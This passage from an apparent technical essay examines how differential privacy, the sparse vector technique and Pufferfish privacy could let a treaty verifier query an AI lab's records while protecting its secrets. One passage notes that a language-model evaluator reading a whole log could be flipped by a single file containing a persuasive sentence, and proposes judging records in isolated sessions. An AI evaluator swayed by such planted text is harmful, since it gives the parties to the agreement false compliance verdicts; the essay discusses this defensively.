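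But to run its own copy, the verifier needs the list of protected facts, and a list that mentioned project C and technique X would be useful intelligence. The prover could instead protect a broad category, such as the use of any training technique by any project, but the censor would then refuse many more questions. Keeping the list secret would avoid this problem, and Biskup and Weibert note that a censor can be less restrictive if users don't know the policy. But the verifier would then have to take the refusals on trust, and it might still guess the list from the pattern of refusals.

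Refusing a question may also hide a real violation, even if the refusal was predictable. If the agreement bans technique X, the verifier is entitled to know that C uses it, so the parties can't let the prover protect facts about activities the agreement restricts. Where permitted and forbidden work are hard to separate, as they may be at a military site, the parties need another procedure for the questions the censor refuses. For example, they might let an inspector both sides trust see the records and report only whether there was a violation.

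If several states share the inspections, one that is friendly to the prover could protect it by asking harmless questions that force the censor to refuse important ones later. In the earlier example, asking about A was enough to block the question about B. Giving each state its own history would prevent this, but then allies could pool their answers. *Policy-Based Secrecy in the Runs & Systems Framework and Controlled Query Evaluation* (Biskup and Tadros, 2010) treats each user of a database separately, which is reasonable only if the users don't cooperate. The parties could instead keep one history and agree in advance on the most important questions, so that the evaluator answers those first.

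Lying is a much worse fit for a treaty than refusing. If the evaluator may lie to protect a secret, an all-clear can mean either that the lab is complying or that the truth was too sensitive to release. The verifier would also inspect the evaluator's program before accepting it, and seems very unlikely to approve a program designed to deceive the verifier. Biskup and Weibert note that if a system only refuses, all the answers it does give are true, which they say can be important in military applications, for example.

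### What the verifier already knows

Refusing and lying both depend on the censor accurately modeling what the verifier knows. Suppose the verifier has learned from a former employee that exactly one of the three projects uses X. It first asks, "Does A or B use X?" A censor that doesn't know about the employee considers all eight combinations possible. Either answer seems to leave C open, so the censor allows the question. But the verifier can infer from a no that C uses X, and from a yes that it doesn't.

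In Biskup and Tadros's description of the theory, an administrator lists what each user supposedly knows before asking any questions. They note that this is only what the system assumes about the user. A hospital might manage to write such a list for its nurses, but a state would find it harder to write one for a foreign intelligence service, whose job includes hiding what it knows.

The censor may release a harmful answer if the list leaves out something the verifier knows, but it will refuse more questions if the prover includes everything the verifier might conceivably know. The list itself is also sensitive. When both sides run copies of the censor, the verifier can read the list and learn which of its sources the prover has discovered.

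Using probabilities doesn't remove this problem. Suppose the prover sets a threshold of 80%, and the censor assumes that the verifier puts the chance that C uses X at 20%. An answer that is four times as likely when C uses X as when it doesn't would raise the chance to 50%, so the censor allows it. But a verifier who has seen a leaked email and already puts the chance at 60% ends up at 86%.

The prover could instead limit the factor by which any answer may change the odds, which is four in this example. The limit would be much more useful if it held whatever the verifier knew beforehand, but exact answers can't guarantee that. A verifier who had already narrowed the records down to two possibilities could learn which was true by asking one question whose exact answer differed between them. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to answer wrongly some of the time, with a probability both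 sides knew.

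## Adding noise and keeping a privacy budget

Suppose the evaluator gives the true answer 80% of the time and the opposite answer 20% of the time, and both sides know this. A yes is four times as likely when the truth is yes as when it is no, so a single reply can change the verifier's odds by at most a factor of four, whatever the verifier knew beforehand.

This method is called *randomized response*. Differential privacy extends the same kind of limit to a whole history of answers and to evaluators that add noise in other ways.

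### The definition

Two logs are *neighbors* if adding, removing or changing a single record turns one into the other. An evaluator *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbors *D* and *D′* and every set *S* of possible answer histories,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The probabilities come only from the evaluator's random choices. *D* might be the lab's real log, and *D′* the same log without the run that tested technique X. If ε is small, every history is almost as likely with that run as without it, so the verifier can learn little from the history about whether the run took place. When δ is zero, the answers can change the verifier's odds between the two logs by at most a factor of e^ε.

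The second parameter, δ, allows for rare failures. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, suggests values such as ε ≈ 1 and δ ≤ 10⁻⁶. δ is kept this small because the definition permits some very bad failures. An evaluator that published each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise released nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With 10,000 records and δ = 10⁻⁶, it would publish at least one record about 1% of the time.

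Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, stress that the guarantee holds no matter what other information is available. But it protects single records, so the answers can still reveal a pattern that runs through hundreds of them.

### Noise on one answer

To satisfy the definition with δ = 0, randomized response gives the true answer with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

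and the opposite answer otherwise. Telling the truth 80% of the time corresponds to ε = ln 4, or about 1.39. The reply depends on the log only through the true answer, so the limit holds for any two logs and not just for neighbors.

With that protection at ε = 0.01, a single reply is of little use to an honest verifier or a spy. The evaluator tells the truth only 50.25% of the time, so the verifier would need about 108,000 independent replies to the same question to be right 95% of the time. At such a small ε, the evaluator can give useful answers only to questions about many records, where a single record makes little difference.

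The usual method for counts has three steps.

1. Count the records that match the question.
2. Add random noise from a *Laplace distribution*, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides.
3. Compare the noisy count with the threshold and report only yes or no.

The noise has to match the question's *sensitivity*, which is the most that one record can change the quantity in step 1. For a count, the sensitivity is 1. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016) set the amount of noise this way in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. For sensitivity Δ, Laplace noise with scale Δ/ε gives ε-differential privacy, because shifting the distribution by Δ changes the probability density at any point by at most a factor of e^ε. Step 3 does not use the records again, so it cannot weaken the guarantee.

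At ε = 0.01, the noise added to a count has a scale of 100 records and stays within 300 records 95% of the time. The answer is therefore very reliable when a lab is well within its limit, but nearly useless when the count is very close to it. Suppose the verifier asks, "Are more than 1,500 of the lab's 10,000 records capabilities research?" If the true count is 1,000, the evaluator correctly says no 99.7% of the time. If it is 1,490, the evaluator wrongly says yes about 45% of the time.

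The noise also weakens the earlier attack, in which an attacker holds a group's count one below the threshold and then adds a record to see whether it matches. With noise of scale 100, the chance of a yes is 50% if the new record matches and 49.5% if it doesn't.

### Adding up the answers

A determined verifier will ask more than once, so the prover needs to know what all the answers cost together. The simplest rule follows from multiplying probabilities. Let *y*₁ to *y*ₖ be the answers. The ratio between the probabilities of the whole history under two neighboring logs is

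Pr[*y*₁, …, *y*ₖ | *D*] / Pr[*y*₁, …, *y*ₖ | *D′*] = ∏ᵢ Pr[*yᵢ* | *D*, earlier answers] / Pr[*yᵢ* | *D′*, earlier answers]

Each of the *k* factors is at most e^ε, so the product is at most e^(*k*ε). This result, that the epsilons add up, is called *basic composition*. The bound still holds if the verifier chooses each question after seeing the previous answers, because those choices depend on the history and not directly on the log. Under basic composition, 1,000 answers at ε = 0.01 give a total ε of 10, which allows the odds to change by a factor of up to about 22,000.

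Steinke shows that no better rule is possible if δ must stay at zero. The worst case is a history in which all the noise points the same way, which is extremely unlikely. With randomized response at ε = 0.01, the chance that all 1,000 replies favor the true log is less than 1 in 10²⁹⁸.

The *privacy loss* of a reply is the natural logarithm of the ratio above for that reply. The total loss usually behaves more like a random walk. If the true answer differs between the two logs, each randomized response adds 0.01 to the total with probability 50.25% and subtracts 0.01 with probability 49.75%. After 1,000 replies, the total averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so it almost never comes near 10.

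*Advanced composition* takes advantage of this by accepting a small δ. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, in *Boosting and Differential Privacy* (2010), proved that *k* answers, each with (ε, δ)-differential privacy, together have (ε′, *k*δ + δ′)-differential privacy for

ε′ = √(2*k* ln(1/δ′)) · ε + *k*ε(e^ε − 1)

The second term covers the average total loss, and the first covers how far the actual total might stray from it. The central step in the proof shows that the average loss from one answer is of order ε² rather than ε. The first term grows only with the square root of *k*, so for small ε, a hundred times as many answers raise the bound on total loss about tenfold, until the second term becomes comparable in size.

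For 1,000 answers at ε = 0.01, with δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 1.66 + 0.10, or about 1.8. For 10,000 answers it gives 5.26 + 1.01, or about 6.3.

| Answers at ε = 0.01 | Basic rule, δ = 0 | Advanced rule, δ = 10⁻⁶ | Lowest possible total, δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.3 | 4.9 |

The advanced rule gives a higher total than the basic one for fewer than 29 answers, but the parties can always use whichever total is lower. Leaving δ aside, a total of 1.8 could take a verifier from 50% to about 85% certainty about whether a run happened. A total of 6.3 could take the same verifier to 99.8%, so it guarantees hardly any privacy.

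The last column comes from *optimal composition*. In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015) worked out exactly how far privacy can degrade over *k* answers and constructed a sequence of mechanisms that reaches that limit. The calculation is easy if every answer has the same ε. If the ε values differ, finding the exact total is #P-complete, or as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, according to *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015). This matters little in practice, because programs can compute the total to any reasonable precision. In that paper's examples, the advanced rule overstates the optimal total by about 30% to 40%.

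All these totals are for a record that can affect every answer. If each weekly question covers only that week's new records, a record affects only one week's answers, and only those answers count toward its total.

### Choosing the precision along the way

The theorems above let the verifier choose each question after seeing earlier answers, but they require the parties to fix the ε of each answer in advance. A verifier would probably want to choose ε along the way too. It might ask routine questions at ε = 0.01 for months, see something odd, and want to use the rest of the budget on one much more accurate answer. The total privacy loss then depends on choices of ε that depend on earlier noisy answers about the log.

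Rogers, Roth and colleagues introduced two tools for this situation in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016). A *privacy filter* stops the questioning when the next answer would exceed a fixed privacy budget. A *privacy odometer* has no fixed budget and reports a running upper limit on the privacy loss so far. The simplest filter checks the budget by adding the next answer's ε to the sum of the earlier ones. The paper proves that this filter is valid even if the verifier chooses each ε during the questioning.

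Their filters based on advanced composition had large constants, which made them impractical. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed most of that cost. For answers with δ = 0, their filter permits the next question only if, counting that question,

√(2 ln(1/δ) · Σ*εᵢ*²) + ½ Σ*εᵢ*² ≤ ε

where ε and δ are the budget for the whole interaction. This is essentially the total that advanced composition would give if the parties had fixed every *εᵢ* beforehand, so the extra freedom costs almost nothing.

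With a total budget of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the filter permits 349 questions at ε = 0.01, compared with 100 under the basic rule. A verifier who had asked 100 such questions could use the rest of the budget on a single question at ε ≈ 0.16, which would reduce the noise scale from 100 records to about six. The filter adds up the squares of the ε values, so one question at ε = 0.1 uses as much of the budget as 100 questions at ε = 0.01.

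The filter uses only the epsilons, not the log. Both sides know the epsilons, so each can track the budget and predict when the questions will end. The stop therefore reveals nothing about the log, just like a refusal by a simulatable censor.

An odometer has to be right at every moment, because the parties may stop at any time, including a time they choose after seeing the answers. This makes its reading slightly higher than the filter formula's. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.01 per answer, one of the odometers that Whitehouse and colleagues designed can be set so that it reads about 1.9 after 1,000 answers and 6.2 after 10,000, compared with 1.7 and 5.8 from the filter formula. An odometer would suit an agreement that leaves the length of the inspections open, but it only measures the loss, so someone still has to decide when to stop.

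Modern accounting software can track the full probability distribution of the privacy loss, which gives a lower total than the formulas above. But the obvious filter, which combines the distributions of all the questions so far and stops when the result exceeds the budget, can let the total go over the budget. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, and Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026), in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, independently proved this limit on how exact the accounting can be.

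The problem arises when two possible next questions carry different kinds of risk. For example, one might be likely to reveal a little while the other has a small chance of revealing a lot, so neither is worse in every respect. Either would fit the budget if the verifier had chosen it from the start. But a verifier that chooses between them based on the previous answer can learn more than either path would allow, and the filter checks only the path the verifier took. Tran and colleagues found examples of this using the kind of noise standard in private machine learning.

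Regehr and colleagues show that the overrun is limited. For an (ε, δ) budget, both parameters grow by at most a factor polylogarithmic in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of rounds. There are also safe ways to get most of the benefit. If every answer has normally distributed noise, the parties can describe each answer by a single number μ, which for a count is one divided by the standard deviation of the noise. In *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Smith and Thakurta (2022) proved that a filter can add up the squares of these numbers and give as strong a guarantee for adaptive choices as for choices fixed in advance. Exact accounting also remains valid when the query menu and the precision of each question are fixed.

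A filter might save more of the budget by looking at the answers, since some noisy answers reveal very little. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, prove that for some sequences of questions this permits arbitrarily more answers under the same guarantee. But when the questioning stops then depends on what the answers reveal, and some natural stopping rules of this kind are not differentially private. Their earlier *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026) describes a valid version that decides whether to accept the next question before taking the current answer into account, and assumes that the next question will be the worst one possible. For an agreement between rivals, a rule that both sides can check on a pocket calculator seems better, even though it permits fewer answers.

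### Paying only for alarms

All these rules count every answer against the privacy budget, including hundreds of routine all-clears. Limiting the number of alarms, which earlier kept the number of possible histories small, can also avoid most of this use of the budget. The *sparse vector technique* is the differentially private version of this idea. *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (Lyu, Su and Li, 2016) gives a version that works as follows.

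1. The parties agree on the maximum number of alarms, *c*, and on the sensitivity Δ, the most that one record can change any quantity the verifier asks about. They divide the total ε into two parts, ε₁ and ε₂.
2. The evaluator draws one random number from a Laplace distribution with scale Δ/ε₁. It keeps this number secret and adds it to every threshold from then on.
3. For each question, it computes the true quantity and adds fresh Laplace noise with scale 2*c*Δ/ε₂.
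4. If the noisy quantity reaches the noisy threshold, it reports an alarm and adds one to its tally.
5. Otherwise it reports an all-clear, and the tally stays the same.
6. After *c* alarms it stops.

The verifier may choose each question and threshold after seeing the earlier answers (*On Differentially Private Mechanisms for Linear Regression*, 2026). The whole history satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, no matter how many questions the verifier asks.

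The proof depends on the one secret number in step 2. It compares the probability that every answer is an all-clear under two neighboring logs. In the second log, each quantity may be up to Δ higher, which would make all-clears less likely. But if the secret number were also Δ higher, every all-clear would be at least as likely as before. Raising the secret number by Δ changes its probability density by at most a factor of e^ε₁, and this factor applies only once, however many all-clears there are.

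Alarms are different, because a higher threshold makes them less likely. The quantity behind an alarm may also be up to Δ lower in the second log, so its noise has to make up a difference of up to 2Δ. With the scale in step 3, each alarm contributes a factor of at most e^(ε₂/*c*). There are at most *c* alarms, so together they contribute at most e^ε₂, and the total is at most e^(ε₁+ε₂).

The size of the noise depends on *c*. For ε = 1 and two alarms, the most accurate split between ε₁ and ε₂ is about 1 to 2.5. The evaluator then adds Laplace noise of scale 3.5 to the threshold and of scale 5.6 to each count. If every true count is below its threshold by a margin of at least 64 records, the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 questions is at most 1%. For 10,000 questions, a margin of 77 records gives the same bound. If the evaluator instead added separate Laplace noise to each of the 1,000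 answers, under the Whitehouse filter with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the margin would have to be about 1,800 records.

*Function Privatization in the Local Model* (2026) gives a guarantee for a version that stops at the first alarm. Suppose ε = 1 and one of the first 1,000 counts exceeds the threshold by at least 32 records. With 99% probability, the alarm comes no later than that count, and the count that triggers it is no more than 53 records below the threshold.

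The savings disappear if alarms are common. *Differentially private testing for relevant dependencies in high dimensions* (2025) describes a statistical application with so many positive answers that the technique's guarantee was ε ≈ 450, "practically equivalent to no privacy at all". The agreement therefore has to define an alarm as the answer both sides expect to be rare. For the question "Did at least 30% of sessions have human approval?", the alarm would be a no. A newer version of the technique, in *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (2025), can count either kind of answer toward the limit and needs no noise on the threshold.

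If the verifier submits all its questions at once, Lyu and colleagues recommend the *exponential mechanism* instead. It picks questions at random but strongly favors those with the highest values, and it found the highest ones more accurately in their tests. However, it always picks something, even if the lab is well within every limit. Its picks might help a verifier decide where to look next, but they aren't enough to indicate that the lab has exceeded a limit.

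### Versions that gave no protection

Several researchers adjusted the technique in ways that broke its privacy guarantee. Lyu and colleagues compared six versions and found that four did not provide the privacy claimed for them. One was in Roth (2011), *The Sparse Vector Technique*, a set of lecture notes based on two earlier papers. The other three came from Lee and Clifton (2014), who looked for items that often occur together; Stoddard and colleagues (2014), who selected features for a classifier; and Chen and colleagues (2015), who published data with many attributes.

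| Version | Main change | What it really guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Roth | reports the noisy count along with each alarm | nothing, for any finite ε |
| Lee and Clifton | noise on the counts does not grow with *c* | (1 + 6*c*)/4 times the claimed ε |
| Stoddard and colleagues | no noise on the counts and no limit on alarms | nothing, for any finite ε |
| Chen and colleagues | no limit on alarms | nothing, for any finite ε |

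Lee and Clifton asked only for counts, which lowers their factor to (1 + 3*c*)/4. But work of this kind allows 50 to 400 positive answers, so the real ε would be about 38 to 300 times the claimed one.

Two questions are enough to break the version that adds no noise to the counts. Suppose 100 other records use technique A and 100 use technique B, and the verifier wants to know which technique a certain run used. It asks whether at least 100 records use A, then whether at least 100 use B. The evaluator adds the same secret number to both thresholds. If the run used B, the counts are 100 for A and 101 for B, and the answers are "no, yes" whenever the secret number is greater than 0 and at most 1. If the run used A, the counts are 101 for A and 100 for B, and no secret number can produce "no, yes". At a claimed ε of 1, the verifier gets "no, yes" about 20% of the time when the run used B, and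 then knows for certain that it did.

The flaw in Roth's version is less obvious. It publishes the noisy count that sets off an alarm. That count must be at least as high as the noisy threshold, so publishing it reveals information about the threshold. The proof that all-clears use none of the privacy budget holds only if the noisy threshold stays secret. An evaluator that reports a count after an alarm therefore has to draw new noise for it and use a separate part of the budget.

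*On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* (Chen and Machanavajjhala, 2015) was the first paper to report errors in some of these versions. Lyu and colleagues later found that its proof was wrong, because the same argument would have shown that the correct version was broken too.

A state whose secrets depend on such a program should check it with software rather than rely on reading the proof. *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* (2018) describes a tool that runs a program many times and looks for outputs whose probabilities differ too much between one log and its neighbor. The paper tests the tool on a correct version of the sparse vector technique and on the major incorrect ones, and the tool recognized the correct version as private. *Proving Differential Privacy with Shadow Execution* (2019) goes further and has a computer check a proof for the program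 itself. For the sparse vector technique, the programmer only had to supply two short annotations and a statement about what stays true during the loop. Both sides could run such checks before they accept the evaluator, though a proof about the program would not cover a faulty source of random numbers.

### Which compliance queries fit

The sensitivity condition rules out many questions that a verifier would want to ask, but counts meet it easily. The question "Did more than 500 sessions last month use a model less than six months old?" has a sensitivity of 1, as does any other question about how many records have some property.

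The cap on capabilities research is harder to handle because records vary widely in size. Suppose the lab has a million chips, which makes 168 million GPU-hours a week. To avoid a ratio, the evaluator can take the hours spent on capabilities research, subtract 15% of all hours, and check whether the result is above zero. If no record can count for more than 10,000 GPU-hours, one record can change this result by at most 10,000. The margin of 64 records from the example with two alarms becomes 640,000 GPU-hours, or about 0.4% of the week's compute. A lab at 14.5% would very probably never set off a false alarm in 1,000 questions.

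But a training run that uses 20,000 chips for the whole week takes 3.36 million GPU-hours. If the sensitivity has to allow for a record that large, the margin becomes 215 million GPU-hours, more than the lab has. If the evaluator instead counts only the first 10,000 GPU-hours of each record, it ignores nearly all of a run that the agreement may be meant to limit. The lab could log the run as 336 separate records of 10,000 GPU-hours. That would make the share accurate again, but the guarantee would protect each piece separately, not the run as a whole.

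Differential privacy is unsuited to questions that a single record can decide. One record can change the answer to "Did any single run use more than 20,000 chips?" from no to yes, and differential privacy is designed to hide the effect of any one record. A small ε therefore also hides a single violation.

Overall judgments by an AI evaluator, such as the verdicts in Rowstron's audits, also have no known sensitivity. If a language model reads the whole log and decides whether the lab's research is mostly automated, nobody can say how much one record might influence the verdict. A single file with a persuasive sentence could reverse it. The model's own randomness doesn't replace added noise, because nobody has matched it to the sensitivity.

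The evaluator can avoid this by judging each record in a fresh session, with nothing from the other records, and then counting the yeses. One record can then change the count by at most 1, whatever the model answers. The model's mistakes still affect the count. If it wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 harmless records, the count is about 100 too high, which is more than the 64-record margin for noise. The parties would have to measure that error rate and allow for it when they set the threshold.

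## Protecting one record versus protecting a whole research programme

Adding noise to a count can hide whether the lab made any particular training run. But the lab's most valuable secrets are often facts about thousands of runs, such as which technique it is investing in most. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020), in *Attribute Privacy*, note that differential privacy is designed to allow such facts to be learned, and that they can include trade secrets.

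### 3,000 runs that share a technique

Suppose 3,000 of the lab's 10,000 records are runs that use synthetic data. The verifier asks for the number, and the evaluator adds Laplace noise of scale 10, which gives ε = 0.1. The reported count is within 30 of the truth 95% of the time, so the verifier learns from one answer that about 30% of the lab's runs use synthetic data. The guarantee still holds, because the answer changes the verifier's odds about any single run by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11.

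Restricting the evaluator to yes-or-no answers doesn't help. With the same noise, the answer to "Do more than 1,000 runs use synthetic data?" would be wrong less than one time in 10⁸⁷.

To hide the technique itself, the evaluator has to make the real log hard to distinguish from one in which all 3,000 runs used something else. *Group privacy* is the protection that differential privacy gives to several records together. Let *D*₀ be the real log, and change one record at a time until *k* records are different. Each step changes the probability of any set *S* of answer histories by at most a factor of e^ε, so

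Pr[*M*(*D*₀) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ … ≤ e^(*k*ε) · Pr[*M*(*Dₖ*) ∈ *S*]

For 3,000 records at ε = 0.1, the factor is e³⁰⁰, which gives no practical protection. To reduce the total ε for the group to 1, the evaluator has to set ε to 1/3,000 per record, which means adding Laplace noise of scale 3,000. That much noise makes checks on compliant programmes unreliable. If the limit is 1,500 runs and the true count is 1,000, the evaluator wrongly reports a violation 42% of the time.

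Small projects get much stronger protection than large ones. If only ten runs concern long-term memory, ε = 0.1 per record gives a combined ε of 1 for all ten. Differential privacy can therefore hide an idea that the lab has just begun to test, but the protection weakens as the project grows.

A single run can also leave traces in many records. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an infectious disease, where deleting one patient's record does not remove the records of the relatives that patient infected. Similarly, if an agent session launches 50 runs, hiding the session means protecting a group of 51 records.

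For yes-or-no questions, randomized response can protect the entire log with less loss of accuracy, because its limit applies to any two logs. At ε = 1, it gives the true answer to a single question 73% of the time, compared with 58% for the noisy count in the example above. But if the same total ε has to cover 52 weekly answers under basic composition, each answer is right only 50.5% of the time.

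### From ε to bits

Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *Differential Privacy*, worked out how much an ε-differentially private system can reveal about a whole database. If it has *u* records with *v* possible values each, the min-entropy leakage is at most

*u* log₂(*v* e^ε / (*v* − 1 + e^ε))

This bound holds whatever the attacker knew beforehand. Suppose each record either uses synthetic data or doesn't, so *v* is 2. At ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.07 bits for one record and 703 bits for all 10,000. At ε = 1, the bound for all 10,000 is about 5,500 bits. Alvim and colleagues proved that the bound is tight, meaning some system with the same ε leaks exactly that much.

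A system needs a very large number of possible outputs to leak 703 bits. For a single yes-or-no answer about the same log, a second bound from the paper applies:

log₂(2e^(*u*ε) / (1 + e^(*u*ε)))

With 10,000 records and ε = 0.1, this bound is practically one bit. It falls to 0.55 bits only when ε is 1/10,000, which gives a group-privacy total of 1 for the entire log. For 52 yes-or-no answers with a combined ε of 0.1, the bound is practically 52 bits, the same as the cap from counting histories. At the usual values of ε, differential privacy therefore does not meaningfully lower the cap for the log as a whole.

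### Why no guarantee covers every secret

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a statistical database that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can achieve this in general, because an attacker may have information from elsewhere. In their example, an attacker who has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can work out Gross's height once a database supplies the average.

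The proof generalises this by using the information in the database's answers as a key to encrypt the secret. The attacker's outside knowledge is the encrypted secret. It is useless alone, but anyone who also gets the answers can decrypt it. Dwork and Naor extend the method to noisy answers with an error-correction technique that recovers the same key from slightly different versions of the answers.

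A one-bit version would work against a lab. Suppose the verifier thinks that yes and no are equally likely answers to its next query, and has no idea whether a certain data center does military work. An insider passes the verifier a note saying, "The center does military work if the answer is yes, and doesn't if the answer is no." Neither the note nor the answer alone reveals anything about the center, but together they reveal whether it does military work.

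Dwork and Naor concede that their attacker is arguably contrived, and an insider who could write that note could have revealed the secret directly. But an ordinary leak can have a similar effect. If an email reveals that half of the lab's synthetic-data runs are for the army, a count of those runs also reveals the size of the military project. The counting cap still applies, so one yes-or-no answer can at most double the verifier's chance of guessing a secret, even if the verifier has the note.

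Differential privacy limits only the effect of Gross's own record, and the database would expose Gross's height even if that record were left out. This limit may reassure someone deciding whether to join a medical study, but it is much less useful to a lab, because the lab supplies every record in the log.

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved a related result in 2011, known as the "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose an evaluator's answers are useful enough to distinguish two possible logs. If a verifier believes that one log could come only from a lab using architecture A, and the other only from a lab using architecture B, the answers reveal the architecture to that verifier. No evaluator can therefore give useful answers and also protect every secret regardless of what the verifier believes, so the designers have to decide which secrets to protect and which beliefs to plan for.

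### Naming the secrets in advance

Kifer and Machanavajjhala later built a framework around that choice in *Pufferfish* (2014). The designer specifies the secrets, the pairs of secrets that the verifier must not be able to tell apart, and a set of beliefs. As *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) explains, each belief θ is a probability distribution over whole databases that an attacker might have in mind. A pair might be "the lab uses architecture A" and "the lab uses architecture B". The evaluator then has to satisfy, for every set *S* of possible answers and every listed belief,

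Pr[*M*(log) ∈ *S* | A, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(log) ∈ *S* | B, θ]

and the same with A and B exchanged. The probabilities now include the verifier's uncertainty about the log as well as the evaluator's noise. A verifier with one of the listed beliefs can change its odds between A and B by at most a factor of e^ε.

*Interpreting Network Differential Privacy* (2025) restates the guarantee as a limit on statistical tests. At ε = 1, a verifier that accepts a 5% chance of concluding "architecture A" when the truth is B has at most a 13.6% chance of concluding A when the truth is A.

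Zhang and colleagues used Pufferfish to define two versions of *attribute privacy*. *Dataset attribute privacy* protects a fact about the records themselves, such as the share of last year's runs that used synthetic data. *Distributional attribute privacy* protects the tendency that produced the records, such as a policy of trying synthetic data on every new model.

Their method for normally distributed quantities shows how this can save noise. Let Δ be the largest difference that the secret can make to the expected answer. The evaluator adds normally distributed noise with variance

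σ² = 2 ln(1.25/δ) · (Δ/ε)² − Var

where Var is how much the true answer varies by chance, in the verifier's eyes, once the secret is fixed. If the formula gives zero or less, the evaluator needs no noise.

Suppose the verifier asks how many of the 10,000 runs lasted more than a day. It expects about half and treats the runs as independent, so the count has a standard deviation of 50. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, if choosing architecture A over B changes the expected count by nine runs or fewer, chance variation already hides the choice, and the evaluator can release the exact count. If the choice changes the expected count by 200 runs, the evaluator needs to add noise with a standard deviation of about 1,060. Protecting all 10,000 records as a group with the same kind of noise would require a standard deviation of about 53,000.

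The most useful result for a query menu is that a question unrelated to the secret needs little or no noise. In one example, a school wants to hide the distribution of its students' family incomes. It can release the exact number of students taller than 5'6", because in the model height gives no further information about income once gender is known. If the school counts only those who also scored above 1,300 on the SAT, it has to add noise, because scores are linked to income.

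### The price of assuming what the verifier believes

These savings depend on how good the list of beliefs is. Zhang and colleagues use an example database of four records, each with one public and one sensitive yes-or-no attribute. The owner releases the number of records with the public attribute and wants to hide the number with the sensitive one. The table shows how the Laplace noise grows as the owner allows for a wider range of beliefs.

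| Chance of having the public attribute, with or without the sensitive one | Noise scale |
|---|---|
| between 40% and 60% | 1/ε |
| between 30% and 70% | 2/ε |
| anything from 0% to 100% | 4/ε |

The last row is the same as group privacy for all four records. A prover who knows nothing about what a foreign verifier believes therefore gains nothing by using attribute privacy instead.

Attribute privacy also assumes that records are independent draws from one distribution. Research records aren't independent, because one promising result can lead to hundreds of follow-up runs, and the log records this dependence in its pointers from job to job. The distributional version also requires the designer to know how each attribute depends on the others. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) relaxes that requirement so that the designer needs this knowledge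 only for the sensitive properties.

Assuming a less informed attacker isn't enough to protect a research direction. *Statistical Privacy* (Breutigam and Reischuk, 2025) studies an attacker who knows the distribution behind a database but not its exact entries. Because of the attacker's uncertainty, less noise has to be added to the answers, but the guarantee still protects only single entries, and the analysis covers only single queries.

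Repeated questions cause a more serious problem. Suppose the evaluator releases an exact count because chance variation of 50 runs hides the architecture's effect. It then releases a second exact count that has the same chance variation but does not depend on the architecture. Either count would be safe to release alone, but together they reveal the effect, because subtracting one from the other removes the chance variation they share.

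Bai and colleagues show that this kind of failure can be total. In one of their examples, the system outputs two databases, one real and one fake. The real one is on the left if secret A is true and on the right if secret B is true. The fake is a random database consistent with whichever secret is false. One output does not change the attacker's odds between A and B. But the system draws a new fake each time, so after a second run the attacker can usually identify the real database by seeing which side has stayed the same.

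They call their examples pathological, but they also prove that ruling them out requires inequalities like those in differential privacy. Pufferfish mechanisms must satisfy these inequalities if their ε values are to add up, and to keep doing so after any further processing of the outputs. They recommend starting from differentially private mechanisms and converting their ε into a Pufferfish guarantee. The conversion depends on how many entries the secret affects strongly and how much it can affect the rest. For a technique that shapes thousands of runs, this approach probably requires much of the noise that Pufferfish was supposed to avoid.

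### Charging against a public reference

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) limits leakage without relying on neighboring records or a list of secrets. It compares each answer with what the system would have produced without the private data. The setting is a person who wants a powerful cloud model's help with a private document. A small model on the person's own device reads the document, while the cloud model receives only a public version of the request. The two models generate the answer together.

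1. The cloud model sends probabilities for the next word or word fragment. These form the public reference.
2. The device shifts the probabilities toward what its small model found in the document, and draws a word.
3. A ledger on the device charges for the size of the shift. If the reference gives word *x* the probability *p*(*x*) and the shifted version gives it *q*(*x*), the charge is Σ *q*(*x*) ln(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)).
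4. If the full shift would cost more than what is left of the budget, the device makes a smaller one. When the budget runs out, it draws from the reference.

The leakage budget is measured in *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With a budget of β nats, the cloud can gain at most β nats of information about the document on average, whatever it believed beforehand. The same bound applies to any single line of the document.

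For a secret with *m* equally likely values, the chance *x* of a correct guess satisfies

*x* ln(*mx*) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − 1/*m*)) ≤ β

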